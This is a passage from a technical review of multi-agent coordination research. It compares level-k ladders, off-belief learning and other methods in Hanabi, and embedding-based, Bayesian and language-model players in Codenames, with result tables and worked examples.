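3. Give each level its own machine, which plays 6,400 games at a time between level k and the stored copy of level k−1.
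4. Adjust level k towards the moves that score best with that partner.
5. After every 50 adjustments, send the new level k to the server and fetch the latest level k−1.
6. Stop all the levels after 24 hours.

A final agent trains at the same time as the agents at each level, as a best response to all of them. It plays about 37 percent of its training games with level 5, 37 percent with level 4, 18 percent with level 3 and 6 percent with level 2, and very few with levels 1 and 0. Only this final agent is then tested with partners it did not train with.

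In the sequential version, which follows the theory more literally, each level trains for 24 hours with an already trained partner before the next level starts. The table gives average scores in the two-player game. The human proxy is a network trained to copy people's moves in about 209,000 games on the website Board Game Arena.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
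| Level 5, trained in sequence | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Level 5, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Level 5 of a cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Best response to all five levels | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

Cui and colleagues suggest that the cognitive hierarchy did worse because most of its partners were at levels 1 and 2, which makes hints less reliable and gives the agent less reason to use them.

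Training the levels one after another failed because each level learned the quirks of one partner. Level-5 agents trained this way scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other training runs. When the levels trained together, the two scores were 23.47 and 23.16.

With unfamiliar level-4 partners, the sequential agents lost all three lives in about 20 percent of games, compared with 0.4 percent with their own partner. The standard error on the 20 percent is 18 points, so a few bad pairings probably account for most of the losses. In more than 90 percent of the cases that Cui and colleagues checked, the agent had predicted a gain from the play that lost the game, which suggests that it was in situations it had never encountered in training.

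A partner that is still learning keeps changing its habits, so the agent one level above can't rely on any one of them. To check this, Cui and colleagues trained a network to guess a player's hidden hand from the course of the game. Its error was higher when the games came from ten snapshots of the level-1 agent during training (1.70) than when they came from the finished agent (1.58). A changing partner's choices reveal less about the cards, so the next agent has to depend more on the literal content of hints. This resembles lowering the rationality parameter in the RSA model, where a listener can infer less from a noisier speaker.

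The improvement from synchronous training doesn't show that a shared level 0 determines all the levels above it. The sequential ladder tested that idea more faithfully, and its runs disagreed with one another. Synchronous training also can't explain all of the improvement since 2020. At level 5, the sequential ladder's cross-play score rose from 6.14 in the earlier work to 17.17 in the new work, a bigger gain than the five points from training the levels together. The two groups used different networks and training systems, which probably account for much of the difference.

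A level-5 agent scored about a point higher with the level-4 partner it had trained for than with another level-5 agent. Level-2 agents, by contrast, scored 9.95 with the level-1 agent they had trained with and 15.67 with level-2 agents from other runs. This is probably because level 1 trained only with a partner that ignores hints, so it never learned to give useful ones.

### Separating the past from the future

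In an ordinary ladder, a level-1 agent assumes that its partner moved randomly in the past and will keep doing so. Assuming random past moves prevents private codes, but assuming random future moves makes cooperation pointless. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption about future moves. Its agent interprets past moves as if an earlier policy, π₀, had chosen them, and expects everyone to follow its own policy, π₁, from now on.

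They demonstrate the difference with a small game. The speaker sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that the listener sees the animal too, or end the game for 1 point. The listener earns 10 points for naming the animal correctly, loses 10 for a wrong answer, or can take half a point instead of guessing. In self-play, agents learn a lamp code worth 10 points. The lamp means "cat" in half the runs and "dog" in the other half, so agents from different runs win 10 points if their codes match and lose 10 if they don't.

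In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-1 speaker ends the game immediately because a random listener would make no use of what it saw, while higher-level speakers use the lamp code. An off-belief speaker at level 1 removes the barrier, for a total of 5 points, because its listener would treat the lamp as random and take the half point, but would name the animal if it saw it.

Let h be everything a player has seen and done so far. The agent first works out how likely each possible set of hidden cards is, given h and the assumption that π₀ chose every past move. Then Q(a | h) is the expected score of action a, averaged over those possibilities, if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The agent chooses

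π₁(a | h) ∝ exp(Q(a | h) / T),

where T is a small positive number. This is the same rule that the RSA speaker uses, with 1/T in place of α.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and T, there is only one such policy in any turn-based game of limited length. The proof works backwards from the final turn. π₀ alone determines the beliefs, so the value of each move depends only on later moves, which are already settled. Equally good actions get equal probability. A random π₀ therefore gives one optimal level-1 policy that uses only the literal content of hints. Replacing π₀ with that policy gives level 2, and so on.

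Hanabi has too many possible histories for an exact calculation. Hu and colleagues first train a network on games played by π₀ to guess a player's own hand from the game's history. While π₁ trains, the program replaces the real hand with one drawn from this network, simulates the move and the partner's reply, and learns from the simulated result.

This table compares cross-play and human-proxy scores with those of the agents that Cui and colleagues trained at all levels simultaneously. The human proxies were trained on similar but not identical collections of games.

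| Level | Cross-play, ladder | Cross-play, off-belief | Proxy, ladder | Proxy, off-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 20.85 | 3.70 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 15.67 | 23.24 | 9.95 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 20.67 | 23.68 | 13.38 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 21.05 | 23.76 | 14.09 | 16.76 |
| 5 | 22.14 | – | 15.86 | – |

Self-play scores for off-belief learning rose from 20.92 at level 1 to 24.10 at level 4. The level-1 score shows that a pair can get almost 21 points without reading anything into each other's choices. At level 1, players could identify both the colour and the rank of more than 60 percent of the cards they played.

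Conventions appear at the higher levels. A level-1 agent hints colour or rank first, whichever is more likely to leave its partner with a playable card. A level-2 agent learns this pattern and infers more from the choice of hint.

Off-belief learning and the best version of the level-k ladder scored about equally well with human proxies. Cui and colleagues report 16.59 for their ladder and 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning, though the original figure for off-belief learning was 16.76. The methods differed more with partners that had fixed habits. With an agent that mostly hinted colours, off-belief learning scored 21.78 and the ladder's best response scored 17.62. With one that mostly hinted ranks, they scored 14.46 and 17.01. Unlike the ladder, off-belief learning needs access to the game's simulator to replace hidden hands.

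### What people do that the levels don't

Experienced human players also rely on conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared these conventions with those of off-belief agents at levels 1 to 5. For every card played, they calculated the probability of failure from hints and visible cards alone, then subtracted the actual failure rate to get what they call the convention gap. A gap near zero means that plays failed about as often as the literal information predicted.

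The gap grew from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2 for people in 425 games from the website hanab.live. Much of the growth came from agents treating a colour hint as "play this". When level 5 agents played a card straight after a colour hint, the expected failure rate based on the literal information was 41 percent, but they failed less than 1 percent of the time.

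On the conventions that both groups use, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so these data don't establish people's level. The groups differ most clearly on the finesse, in which the speaker hints at one card and the listener takes this as a cue to play another, unhinted card. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card, the chance of failure based on the literal meaning of the hints was 70 percent, but they failed only 6 percent of the time. Level 5 hardly ever made such plays.

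Each off-belief level can learn only the meanings present in the play of the level below, so a higher level can't learn to use a hint about one card to signal another if no lower level does. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as a possible explanation for the absence of the finesse. The people in their data belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so many probably learned the finesse from a guide rather than by reasoning about a partner. Even without the finesse, level 5 scored higher on average than these people (24.16 against 18.52).

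### Playing with unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

The proxies that Cui and colleagues used copied human moves but often failed in unfamiliar situations. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) built stronger proxies from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live. These proxies first learned to copy people, then practised in self-play with a penalty for departing from human moves. When paired with copies of themselves, they averaged 22.8 points.

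In the published two-player results, off-belief learning at level 4 scored highest, averaging 21.04 points over 1,000 games. It used no human data, whereas an agent trained as a best response to a model of play from 1,858 human games scored 19.41. Other-Play scored 13.91 and ordinary self-play 10.16.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also achieved high cross-play scores that year, with a much simpler method. It used ordinary self-play but gave agents a larger bonus for being unpredictable during training, which discourages them from committing to an arbitrary code. After training, the agent always takes the action it rates most likely. Increasing the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 raised two-player cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, compared with 24.30 for a six-level version of off-belief learning.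 Each run took over 40 hours, while the six levels took more than 240.

Forkel and colleagues also proved that, for an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, but that policy can be bad. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier carries a penalty of 8, agents random enough to avoid private codes can't rely on the listener to guess correctly, so the speaker ends the game immediately. The method also failed in Yokai, another cooperative card game.

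*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) presents an agent that receives the game as text so that it can play with different partners and in teams of different sizes. In exchange for this flexibility, it gives up some of the points a specialised strategy could score.

High cross-play scores poorly predicted how well agents would play with human-like partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested several methods with the two proxies from the 2025 challenge and with a bot that follows the written conventions of the hanab.live community. They also tested programs that language models had written for the game. The last row shows a neural network trained in self-play and rewarded for choosing the same moves as one of these programs.

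| Player | Cross-play | With human proxies | With convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a large bonus for unpredictability | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
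| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program by GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

With a human proxy as partner, off-belief learning at level 4 still scores about as well as the best program that received no conventions. Its score is lower here than in the 2025 challenge, perhaps because Chirra and colleagues averaged over four training runs. With the convention bot, every agent that trained without language models scored below 6. The bot plays by a system of conventions that players are taught, and level-by-level training that starts from random moves cannot discover which system a community happened to adopt. Agents that received the conventions in writing did far better, and the guided network scored more with the bot than the bot scores with itself (21.05).

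The level-k ladder of Cui and colleagues appears in neither of these comparisons. Its best cross-play score, 23.29, is now more than a point below that of self-play with a large bonus for unpredictability, which has no levels. The human-proxy scores still give some support for levels, since off-belief learning at level 4 beat the self-play method by eight points. But the level-6 version beat it by only three, and the two versions used different learning algorithms, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the extra depth or the change of algorithm lowered the score.

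## Computer players of Codenames built as a hierarchy

Hanabi agents have to settle on meanings for their hints during training, but a Codenames clue is an English word that already has a meaning. Designers of Codenames programs can therefore start the hierarchy with a literal listener instead of a random player. But programs use different measures of how words are related, and two programs whose measures conflict can play together as badly as two Hanabi agents that learned different meanings for their hints.

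### Picking the nearest words

Most later programs follow a design from *Cooperation and Codenames* (2019), in which Kim, Ruzmaykin and colleagues describe players they wrote for a Codenames competition. The competition uses a one-team version of the game. The other team never moves, but its words stay on the board, and the players lose if they pick the assassin or uncover all the other team's words before their own.

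The listener uses a word embedding to measure the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the clue to every word on the board, and picks the nearest. The speaker also has an embedding and assumes that the listener uses the same one. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (Archibald and Brosnahan, 2024) describes a later version of this speaker. For every possible clue, it counts how many of the team's words are closer to the clue than the nearest word that isn't the team's. It gives the clue with the highest count and states that count as the number. If several clues tie, it picks the one with the smallest average distance to the words counted for it.

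The distances in this example are invented. LION, TIGER, CRAB and HAWK belong to the team, PANTHER and HAMMER are bystanders, and the other words on the board are far from both clues.

| Clue | LION | TIGER | PANTHER | CRAB | HAWK | HAMMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feline | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| claw | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the speaker's word embedding, "feline" is closer to the targets LION and TIGER than to PANTHER, a word to avoid, so it scores two. "Claw" is closest to PANTHER, so it scores zero. The speaker says "feline: 2", and a literal listener using the same embedding guesses both targets. The listener is at level 0, and the speaker is at level 1 because it simulates that listener.

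Kim and colleagues paired every speaker with every listener for 30 games. Pairs with the same embedding won every game because the speaker could predict its partner's guesses exactly. Pairs with different embeddings still won more than 80 percent of their games on average. But when the listener used WordNet, a hand-built database of relations such as "a poodle is a kind of dog", embedding speakers won only between 3 and 37 percent of their games. The speakers also had a limit on how far a clue could be from the words it covered. A strict limit made them safer but slower, at about one word per clue, while a loose limit sometimes let them win in three turns.

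Jaramillo, Charity and colleagues (2020), in *Word Autobots*, tested two programs with ten people. One used vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, and the other combined two standard embeddings, word2vec and GloVe. The combined program won every game when paired with a copy of itself, but a perfect score of this kind is weak evidence of how well a program plays with people.

| Program's word vectors | Program speaks, person listens | Person speaks, program listens |
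|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 wins in 10 | 3 wins in 10 |
| word2vec and GloVe | 4 wins in 10 | 8 wins in 10 |

With ten games in each cell, the difference between 6 and 4 wins could easily be chance, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 8 against 3 about one time in 14. The drop from ten wins to four is harder to attribute to chance. Players also noticed that the program might repeat its clue after a wrong guess. It chose the best clue for the current board, which had hardly changed.

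### Ruling out boards

A literal listener ignores part of what the speaker's choice of clue reveals. Joseph Bills and Christopher Archibald proposed a "deductive hierarchy" in 2023 to make use of it, and Bills, Archibald and Blaylock (2025), in *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy*, describe how it works. It is a ladder that starts from a literal listener, but its labels count a speaker and a listener as a pair, so they run at half the pace of the levels used here:

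| Level | Player | Label in the deductive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Literal listener | G0 |
| 1 | Speaker who expects G0 | S0 |
| 2 | Listener who expects S0 | G1 |
| 3 | Speaker who expects G1 | S1 |
| 4 | Listener who expects S1 | G2 |

Each speaker simulates how the listener below it would respond to every clue it could give, and chooses the clue that leads that listener to uncover the most team words. Each listener keeps track of which boards are still possible, where a board is one way of assigning the 25 words to the two teams, the bystanders and the assassin. When it hears a clue, it discards every board on which it would have expected a different clue.

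In the earlier "feline: 2" example, the listener correctly guesses LION and TIGER. The rules allow a third guess, and the next closest word is PANTHER. If PANTHER belonged to the team, "feline" would have covered three words, and a speaker who always covers as many as possible would have said "feline: 3" or given another clue for three or more. The speaker said 2, so PANTHER can't belong to the team, and a level-2 listener skips it now and on every later turn.

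The same reasoning applies to words that have nothing to do with cats. If KNIFE, FORK and SPOON are on the board and "cutlery" is close to all three and to nothing else, a speaker whose team owned all three would have said "cutlery: 3". So a level-2 listener who hears "feline: 2" knows that at least one of them doesn't belong to the team. This doesn't identify any single word, but each such inference rules out some of the possible boards. When a word belongs to the team on every remaining board, the listener uses its extra guess on it.

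Programs can't check every possible board, because there are about 210 billion at the start of a game and the listener would have to work out the speaker's best clue for each one. Instead, the programs use a random sample of boards that fit the words already uncovered.

The higher levels gain their advantage on later turns. CRAB and HAWK are still to be found, and "claw" fits both, but PANTHER is closer to it. A level-1 speaker models its partner as a literal listener, who would choose PANTHER, so it needs two turns, with clues such as "shellfish: 1" and "talon: 1". A level-3 speaker models its partner as a level-2 listener that has already ruled PANTHER out, so it can say "claw: 2".

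The level-2 listener models a level-1 speaker, which wouldn't say "claw: 2" on any remaining board. The listener therefore keeps its beliefs unchanged and guesses the closest words it hasn't ruled out, CRAB and HAWK. A level-4 listener models a level-3 speaker, which does give this kind of clue. That speaker would have said "claw: 3" if HAMMER, the next closest word, were on the team, so the listener can infer that it isn't.

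### When the levels don't match

Bills and colleagues report that in an abstract version of Codenames, pairs higher in the hierarchy did better than lower pairs, and players who weren't neighbours in the hierarchy did poorly together. The example suggests why. If a level-3 speaker says "claw: 2" to a literal listener, the listener points to PANTHER, which ends the turn, or the whole game if PANTHER is the assassin.

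A listener that reasons too deeply fails in a different way. Suppose a level-1 speaker, who can't use "claw", says "shellfish: 1" on the second turn. A level-4 listener finds CRAB, then reasons that a level-3 speaker whose team owned both CRAB and HAWK would have said "claw: 2". It wrongly concludes that HAWK isn't on the team. When the speaker later says "talon: 1", the listener points to another word instead of HAWK. The mistake can last because the listener resets its beliefs only when it uncovers a word it thought impossible, and it won't point to HAWK.

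Even when the speaker and listener are at neighbouring levels, the listener can safely skip PANTHER only if it ranks the words around "feline" as the speaker does. If the speaker's embedding places a bystander such as KITTEN closer to "feline" than PANTHER, the speaker will stop at two even if PANTHER is on the team. The speaker must also always claim every word it can. If it says 2 to be safe, or doesn't notice PANTHER, the listener will skip a correct word.

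The RSA listener from the coloured-shapes game draws the same kind of inference from the absence of a better clue, but it only lowers the probability of an interpretation, whereas the deductive listener sets it to zero.

### Choosing an embedding by its results

Archibald and Brosnahan deal with unfamiliar partners without using any levels beyond the first. Their program contains several complete players, each with its own embedding, and chooses one to act on each turn. It learns from the outcomes which player suits the partner.

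The choice is a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance the best machine so far against those not yet tried often enough. For each internal player, the program computes

average rating + c × √(log N / n),

where N is the number of turns so far, n is the number on which it used this player, and c is 0.5. It uses the player with the highest total. If player A has averaged 1.5 over ten turns and player B 1.2 over two, the totals are 1.75 and 1.76, so B gets another try.

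The rating of a turn depends on how many team words the listener found and how the turn ended. Finding three words without a mistake rates 2.27, finding one rates 1.71, and hitting the assassin with the first guess rates −9.74. Archibald and Brosnahan fitted these numbers to simulated games between randomly generated teams, so that the difference d between two teams' average ratings would give the first team's chance of winning, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The fit is good for typical teams but not for extreme ones. The formula gives a team that finds three words on every turn a 64 percent chance of beating a team that always finds one, but the first team would win every game.

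In tests, the program played each role in runs of 50 games with the same partner. It often did nearly as well as the best of its internal players would have done with that partner, even though it started with no information about the partner.

This learning is slow partly because a bad turn lowers the rating of the embedding the program used, but tells it nothing about the others unless they would have produced the same clue. The program could often identify the listener's embedding from the particular wrong guess by working out what a listener with each embedding would have guessed.

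### Beliefs about the partner

Bills and colleagues built players that do this. They describe a partner type as an embedding together with a level in the deductive hierarchy. The player assigns a probability P(m) to each type m and, after seeing the partner take an action a, applies Bayes' rule:

P(m | a) ∝ P(a | m) × P(m).

The players in the hierarchy always do the same thing in the same situation, so if the partner does something that no type would do, the probability of every type falls to zero and the player can't learn anything more. Bills and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise to the clue's position in the embedding before working out the response, so that a type sometimes chooses the second-nearest word instead of the nearest.

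#### The speaker

Suppose the speaker considers two types of listener, A and B, equally likely. It simulates each type ten times with different noise. Type A points to LION and TIGER in seven of the simulations and type B in one. The speaker adds 1 to each count so that no guess is treated as impossible. If the real listener points to LION and TIGER, the odds become 8 to 2 in favour of type A, a probability of 80 percent. If the counts for the listener's guess on the next turn are six and one, the odds become 8 × 7 to 2 × 2, and the probability of type A rises to 93 percent.

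The speaker then chooses the clue with the highest expected utility. A team word is worth 1 point, one of the other team's words −1, and a bystander 0. The assassin subtracts as many points as the team has words, and every turn subtracts 1. In a longer version of the paper, Bills, Blaylock and Archibald (2024) explain that these values add up to the final score in a variant of solitaire Codenames where the players count the words they found and subtract their mistakes and turns.

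Suppose a safe clue would uncover two words with either type of listener, for a utility of 1. A bolder clue would uncover three words with type A, for a utility of 2, but would lead type B to two team words and then the assassin. With nine team words on the board, that outcome has a utility of 2 − 9 − 1 = −8. The bold clue has the higher expected utility only when the probability of type A is above 90 percent. At 80 percent, its expected utility is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, so the speaker gives the safe clue. At 93 percent, it is about 1.3, so the speaker gives the bold one.

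Noise also makes the speaker careful when two words are almost equally close to a clue. "Feline" is only slightly closer to TIGER than to PANTHER, so the simulated listener might point to PANTHER before TIGER in three simulations out of ten. If PANTHER is a bystander, "feline: 2" is worth 0.7, and the speaker prefers it to a certain clue for one word, such as "mane: 1", which is worth 0. If PANTHER is the assassin, "feline: 2" is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, and the speaker gives "mane: 1" instead. The 2019 speaker would give the same clue in both cases, because it treats all words outside its team alike.

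#### The listener

The listener infers the board and the type of speaker together. It draws 1,000 or 10,000 possible boards. For each combination of a board and a speaker type, it finds the clue that speaker would have given, then calculates the probability that noise would turn that clue into the one it heard. It adds up these probabilities over the speaker types to estimate how likely each board is, and over the boards to estimate how likely each speaker type is.

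Two thresholds control how much the listener relies on deduction. If the number in the clue is n, the listener goes through the n words nearest to the clue and treats each as certainly on the team if its estimated probability is above the skip threshold. It then considers only words whose probability reaches the belief threshold, and points to the one with the highest expected utility.

Bills and colleagues tried three settings of the listener's two thresholds. The deductive listener has a skip threshold of 0 and a belief threshold of 1, so it trusts the clue completely unless it has ruled a word out. The purely probabilistic listener has a skip threshold of 1 and a belief threshold of 0, and goes by expected utility alone. The mixed listener has both thresholds at 0.5.

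Suppose the listener has already found one word this turn, and the next word has a 45 percent chance of being on the team, 30 percent of being the other team's, 20 percent of being a bystander and 5 percent of being the assassin. The deductive listener points to it, because it isn't ruled out. The probabilistic listener stops, because the expected utility of pointing to it is 0.45 − 0.30 − 0.05 × 9 = −0.30. The mixed listener stops too, since 45 percent is below both of its thresholds.

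### Win rates with familiar and unfamiliar partners

All the Bayesian players knew four embeddings: word2vec, a 300-dimensional GloVe, ConceptNet Numberbatch and Dict2Vec. They played with partners who used one of these, and with partners who used one of four others: a 100-dimensional GloVe, FastText, ELMo, and a combination of word2vec and GloVe. In half of the conditions, the experimenters also added noise to the clues themselves. Each pairing played 500 games. The table shows the speakers' average win rates:

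| Speaker | Familiar listeners | Unfamiliar listeners | Familiar, noisy clues | Unfamiliar, noisy clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed speaker | 0.926 | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.468 |
| Bayesian, assumes no noise | 0.960 | 0.761 | 0.370 | 0.477 |
| Bayesian, assumes noise | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.450 | 0.625 |

The best fixed speaker seems to have been chosen separately for each listener, since it won every game with three of the four familiar embeddings, which no single fixed speaker could do. That makes it a demanding baseline, so beating it by 15 points with unfamiliar listeners is a strong result.

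Two of the unfamiliar embeddings, the smaller GloVe and the combination, are easier to play with because they are closely related to familiar ones. The noise-assuming speaker won 97 percent of games with the smaller GloVe and 99 percent with the combination. Its lead over the best fixed speaker was larger with FastText, where it won 80 percent compared with 61 percent, and with ELMo, where it won 72 percent compared with 54 percent.

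Bills and colleagues think that the speaker quickly learns which of its listener types is the best match and then gives clues that allow for the remaining differences. Allowing for those differences probably matters more. With unfamiliar listeners, the Bayesian speaker that assumes no noise was only four points better than the best fixed speaker, even though it also learns about its partner. The other eleven points came when the speaker assumed noise and avoided close calls. The experiment didn't include a fixed speaker that assumed noise, which would have shown how much the beliefs about partners add.

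Caution lowers the speaker's win rate when the partner is exactly as expected. With a word2vec listener and no noise, the noise-assuming speaker won 83 percent of games, while the other Bayesian speaker won all of them. With familiar partners, the other Bayesian speaker's lead over the fixed speaker comes entirely from Dict2Vec, where it won 86 percent of games and the fixed speaker with the same embedding won 70 percent. A pair with the same embedding can lose when the speaker has no safe clue to give. Bills and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian speaker can then at least steer the listener away from the assassin, an advantage unrelated to learning about the partner.

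The Bayesian listeners were much less successful with unfamiliar partners:

| Listener | Familiar speakers | Unfamiliar speakers | Familiar, noisy clues | Unfamiliar, noisy clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed listener | 0.926 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.608 |
| Deductive, assumes no noise | 0.975 | 0.534 | 0.670 | 0.423 |
| Deductive, assumes noise | 0.962 | 0.522 | 0.733 | 0.425 |
| Mixed, assumes no noise | 0.880 | 0.514 | 0.626 | 0.417 |
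| Mixed, assumes noise | 0.875 | 0.494 | 0.740 | 0.407 |
| Probabilistic, assumes no noise | 0.783 | 0.408 | 0.549 | 0.333 |
| Probabilistic, assumes noise | 0.791 | 0.428 | 0.648 | 0.331 |

One of the Bayesian listeners had the best average with familiar speakers, both with and without noise. With unfamiliar speakers, the best Bayesian listener had a win rate 17 percentage points lower than the best fixed listener's.

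The deductive listener did best when the clues had no noise, which Bills and colleagues attribute to its speed. It draws strong conclusions from each clue and immediately switches to whichever speaker type currently leads. In a short game, a quick rough guess about the partner is more useful than a slow accurate one.

It also gives the best evidence in these tables that deduction helps. With a Dict2Vec speaker, the deductive listener won 96 percent of games, compared with 70 percent for the best fixed listener. With the other three familiar speakers, a fixed listener already won every game, so deduction could not raise the win rate. Win rate is a poor measure of the hierarchy for this reason, and because it ignores the number of turns, which deduction is supposed to reduce.

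### Why listeners learn less than speakers

Bills and colleagues attribute the difference between the roles to what each player can observe. The speaker knows the board, so it uses the listener's guesses only to infer what kind of listener it has. The listener has to use each clue to learn about both the board and the speaker, so it learns less about either one.

Suppose there are two boards, X and Y, and two types of speaker, A and B, with all four combinations equally likely. Speaker A would give a certain clue only on board X, and speaker B only on board Y. A listener who hears the clue learns that the combination is either A with X or B with Y, but each speaker and each board still has a probability of 50 percent. Anyone who heard the clue and could see that the board was X would know that the speaker was A.

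The listener gets part of that information later, when its guesses uncover some of the board. The algorithms in the longer version of the paper don't appear to use it fully. They update the probability of each speaker type when a clue arrives, before the listener guesses, and don't reconsider which type best explains the clue once its words are revealed. A listener that reconsidered old clues this way might catch up somewhat.

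The comparison is also confounded because the listeners differ in level. The fixed and Bayesian speakers are all at level 1, since they expect a literal listener. The fixed listeners are literal, but the Bayesian listeners are at level 2, since they expect a level-1 speaker and reason about the clues it didn't give. Unlike literal listeners, they can therefore make the PANTHER mistake whenever an unfamiliar speaker ranks words differently. Some of the 17-point deficit may come from this extra reasoning step and not from slow learning.

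A listener that learned about the speaker's embedding but interpreted clues literally would separate the effect of learning from the effect of the extra level of reasoning. Archibald and Brosnahan's program guesses this way, though it learns from results rather than by Bayes' rule. They report that it often came close to its best internal player, but they used different partners and a different measure, so this is only weak evidence that the extra level is the problem.

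The experiments didn't test the paper's most distinctive idea, inferring a partner's level. The partner types that the players considered differed only in their embeddings, and Bills and colleagues say that practical difficulties kept them from going beyond the first level of the hierarchy. The results therefore show what happens when partners disagree about words, but not whether a player can recognise and adjust to a partner who reasons more or less deeply than expected.

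### Playing with people

Every partner in these experiments was another program, and Bills and colleagues name play with people as the next step. The published tests with people mostly concern fixed players. The study by Jaramillo and colleagues included ten people. Archibald and Brosnahan mention DETECT, a way of scoring clues that helped human listeners identify the intended words more accurately, though that work didn't use the full game.

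White and colleagues' speaker, built to adapt to a partner's level of education, has also played only with simulated partners. Zhu's MIT master's thesis, *Towards a Strong, Human-Compatible Codenames AI Agent* (2025), combines game-theoretic planning with scores from a language model, aiming for a player that is both strong and good with human partners. Bills and colleagues wrote that embedding-based players were still the best, but *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model players adapt to a wider range of partners.

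A literal listener may be a reasonable model of a person. *Strategy and structure in Codenames* compared people with the language model GPT-4 and found that both rely on judging how related pairs of words are. A nearest-word listener also relies on these judgements, but gets them from an embedding.

The deductions that the higher levels rely on look much less safe with people. In the Codenames Duet games that Shaikh and colleagues collected, most clues were for a single word. Some boards probably offered no good clue for two words, but some speakers must have been cautious or have stopped looking once they had a clue for one, as speakers in Connector tended to do. A level-2 listener would take every "1" as proof that the next closest word belongs to someone else.

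These recorded games could show how much that would hurt play. For each clue, a program could find the word that comes just after those the speaker intended, and check how often it was another word the speaker wanted the partner to find. If it often was, a listener playing with people should treat the number as a weak hint and lower the word's probability a little, as an RSA listener would.

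## Language models as clue-givers and guessers

An embedding program chooses its clues from a fixed list of words by a calculation that anyone can inspect. A language model can use almost any word, but it is much harder to see why it chose one. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval) describes a game in which OpenAI's o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts: 3" and a second copy of the model correctly guessed SCHOOL, SPELL and LION. None of the study's three embedding programs had "Hogwarts" in its vocabulary.

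A clue that goes with all three targets doesn't reveal the speaker's level. A level-0 speaker would choose it because it fits the targets, while a level-1 speaker would choose it after predicting which words a listener would pick. Two copies of a language model also share the same associations, as two copies of an embedding program do.

Researchers can separate these explanations by designing boards on which the strongest association makes a bad clue. They can also keep the words the same and change what the partner knows, because a player that relies only on association will give the same answer either way.

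### Pairs of models in Codenames

Stephenson and colleagues tested nine language models, with 100 games for each pairing. In the one-team version, a pair's score is the number of turns it needs to find its nine words, and hitting the assassin counts as 25, so lower is better. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B played in every combination, and the other five models played only with copies of themselves. All nine date from 2024 or January 2025, so the scores say little about how well current models play. This table averages the published results for each group of pairings:

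| Pairing | Score | Games lost | Turns in games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with itself | 8.4 | 13% | 5.9 |
| o3-mini with itself | 9.7 | 19% | 6.1 |
| Four language models, each with itself | 10.5 | 15% | 7.9 |
| Four language models, with each other | 10.9 | 17% | 8.1 |
| Three embedding programs, each with itself | 5.9 | 0% | 5.9 |
| word2vec and GloVe with each other | 12.3 | 23% | 8.5 |

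Lower scores are better, and pairing different language models barely worsened the score. The gap between 10.5 and 10.9 could easily be chance. Pairing word2vec with GloVe roughly doubled the score. This suggests that language models cope better than embedding programs with unfamiliar partners. However, Stephenson and colleagues never got reliable results from teams that mixed the two, because the embedding programs produced errors when a language model used a word they didn't have.

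An embedding speaker could still play with a language-model listener, which can handle nearly any word, and Stephenson and colleagues suggest trying this. Such a speaker would test the listener harder than another language model does, because embedding clues can be strange. In one game, word2vec gave the clue "deer: 3" for BUCK, BEAR and ROBIN.

Several of the language models' mistakes are the kind a level-0 player would make. GPT-4o gave the clue "picnic: 2" when its remaining words were PLATE, TRUNK and BEACH, and the listener chose PLATE and then JAM, which belonged to someone else. Llama gave "spark: 2" when BOLT was the assassin. A speaker that had predicted the listener's guesses should have rejected both clues.

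Listeners made a similar mistake. After "wizard: 1", o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, each playing as the listener, correctly chose STAFF but then used their extra guess on HOOD, which belonged to the other team. A level-2 listener would have ruled out HOOD, just as it ruled out PANTHER after "feline: 2". The two o1 models took an extra guess on about 15 percent of turns, compared with fewer than 6 percent for the other models.

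These are anecdotes from thousands of turns, and the instructions may partly explain them. The prompt told listeners to choose the word "most associated with this clue", which is what a literal listener does. A listener that followed this instruction exactly would ignore what the speaker's choice of clue revealed, even if it could reason more deeply.

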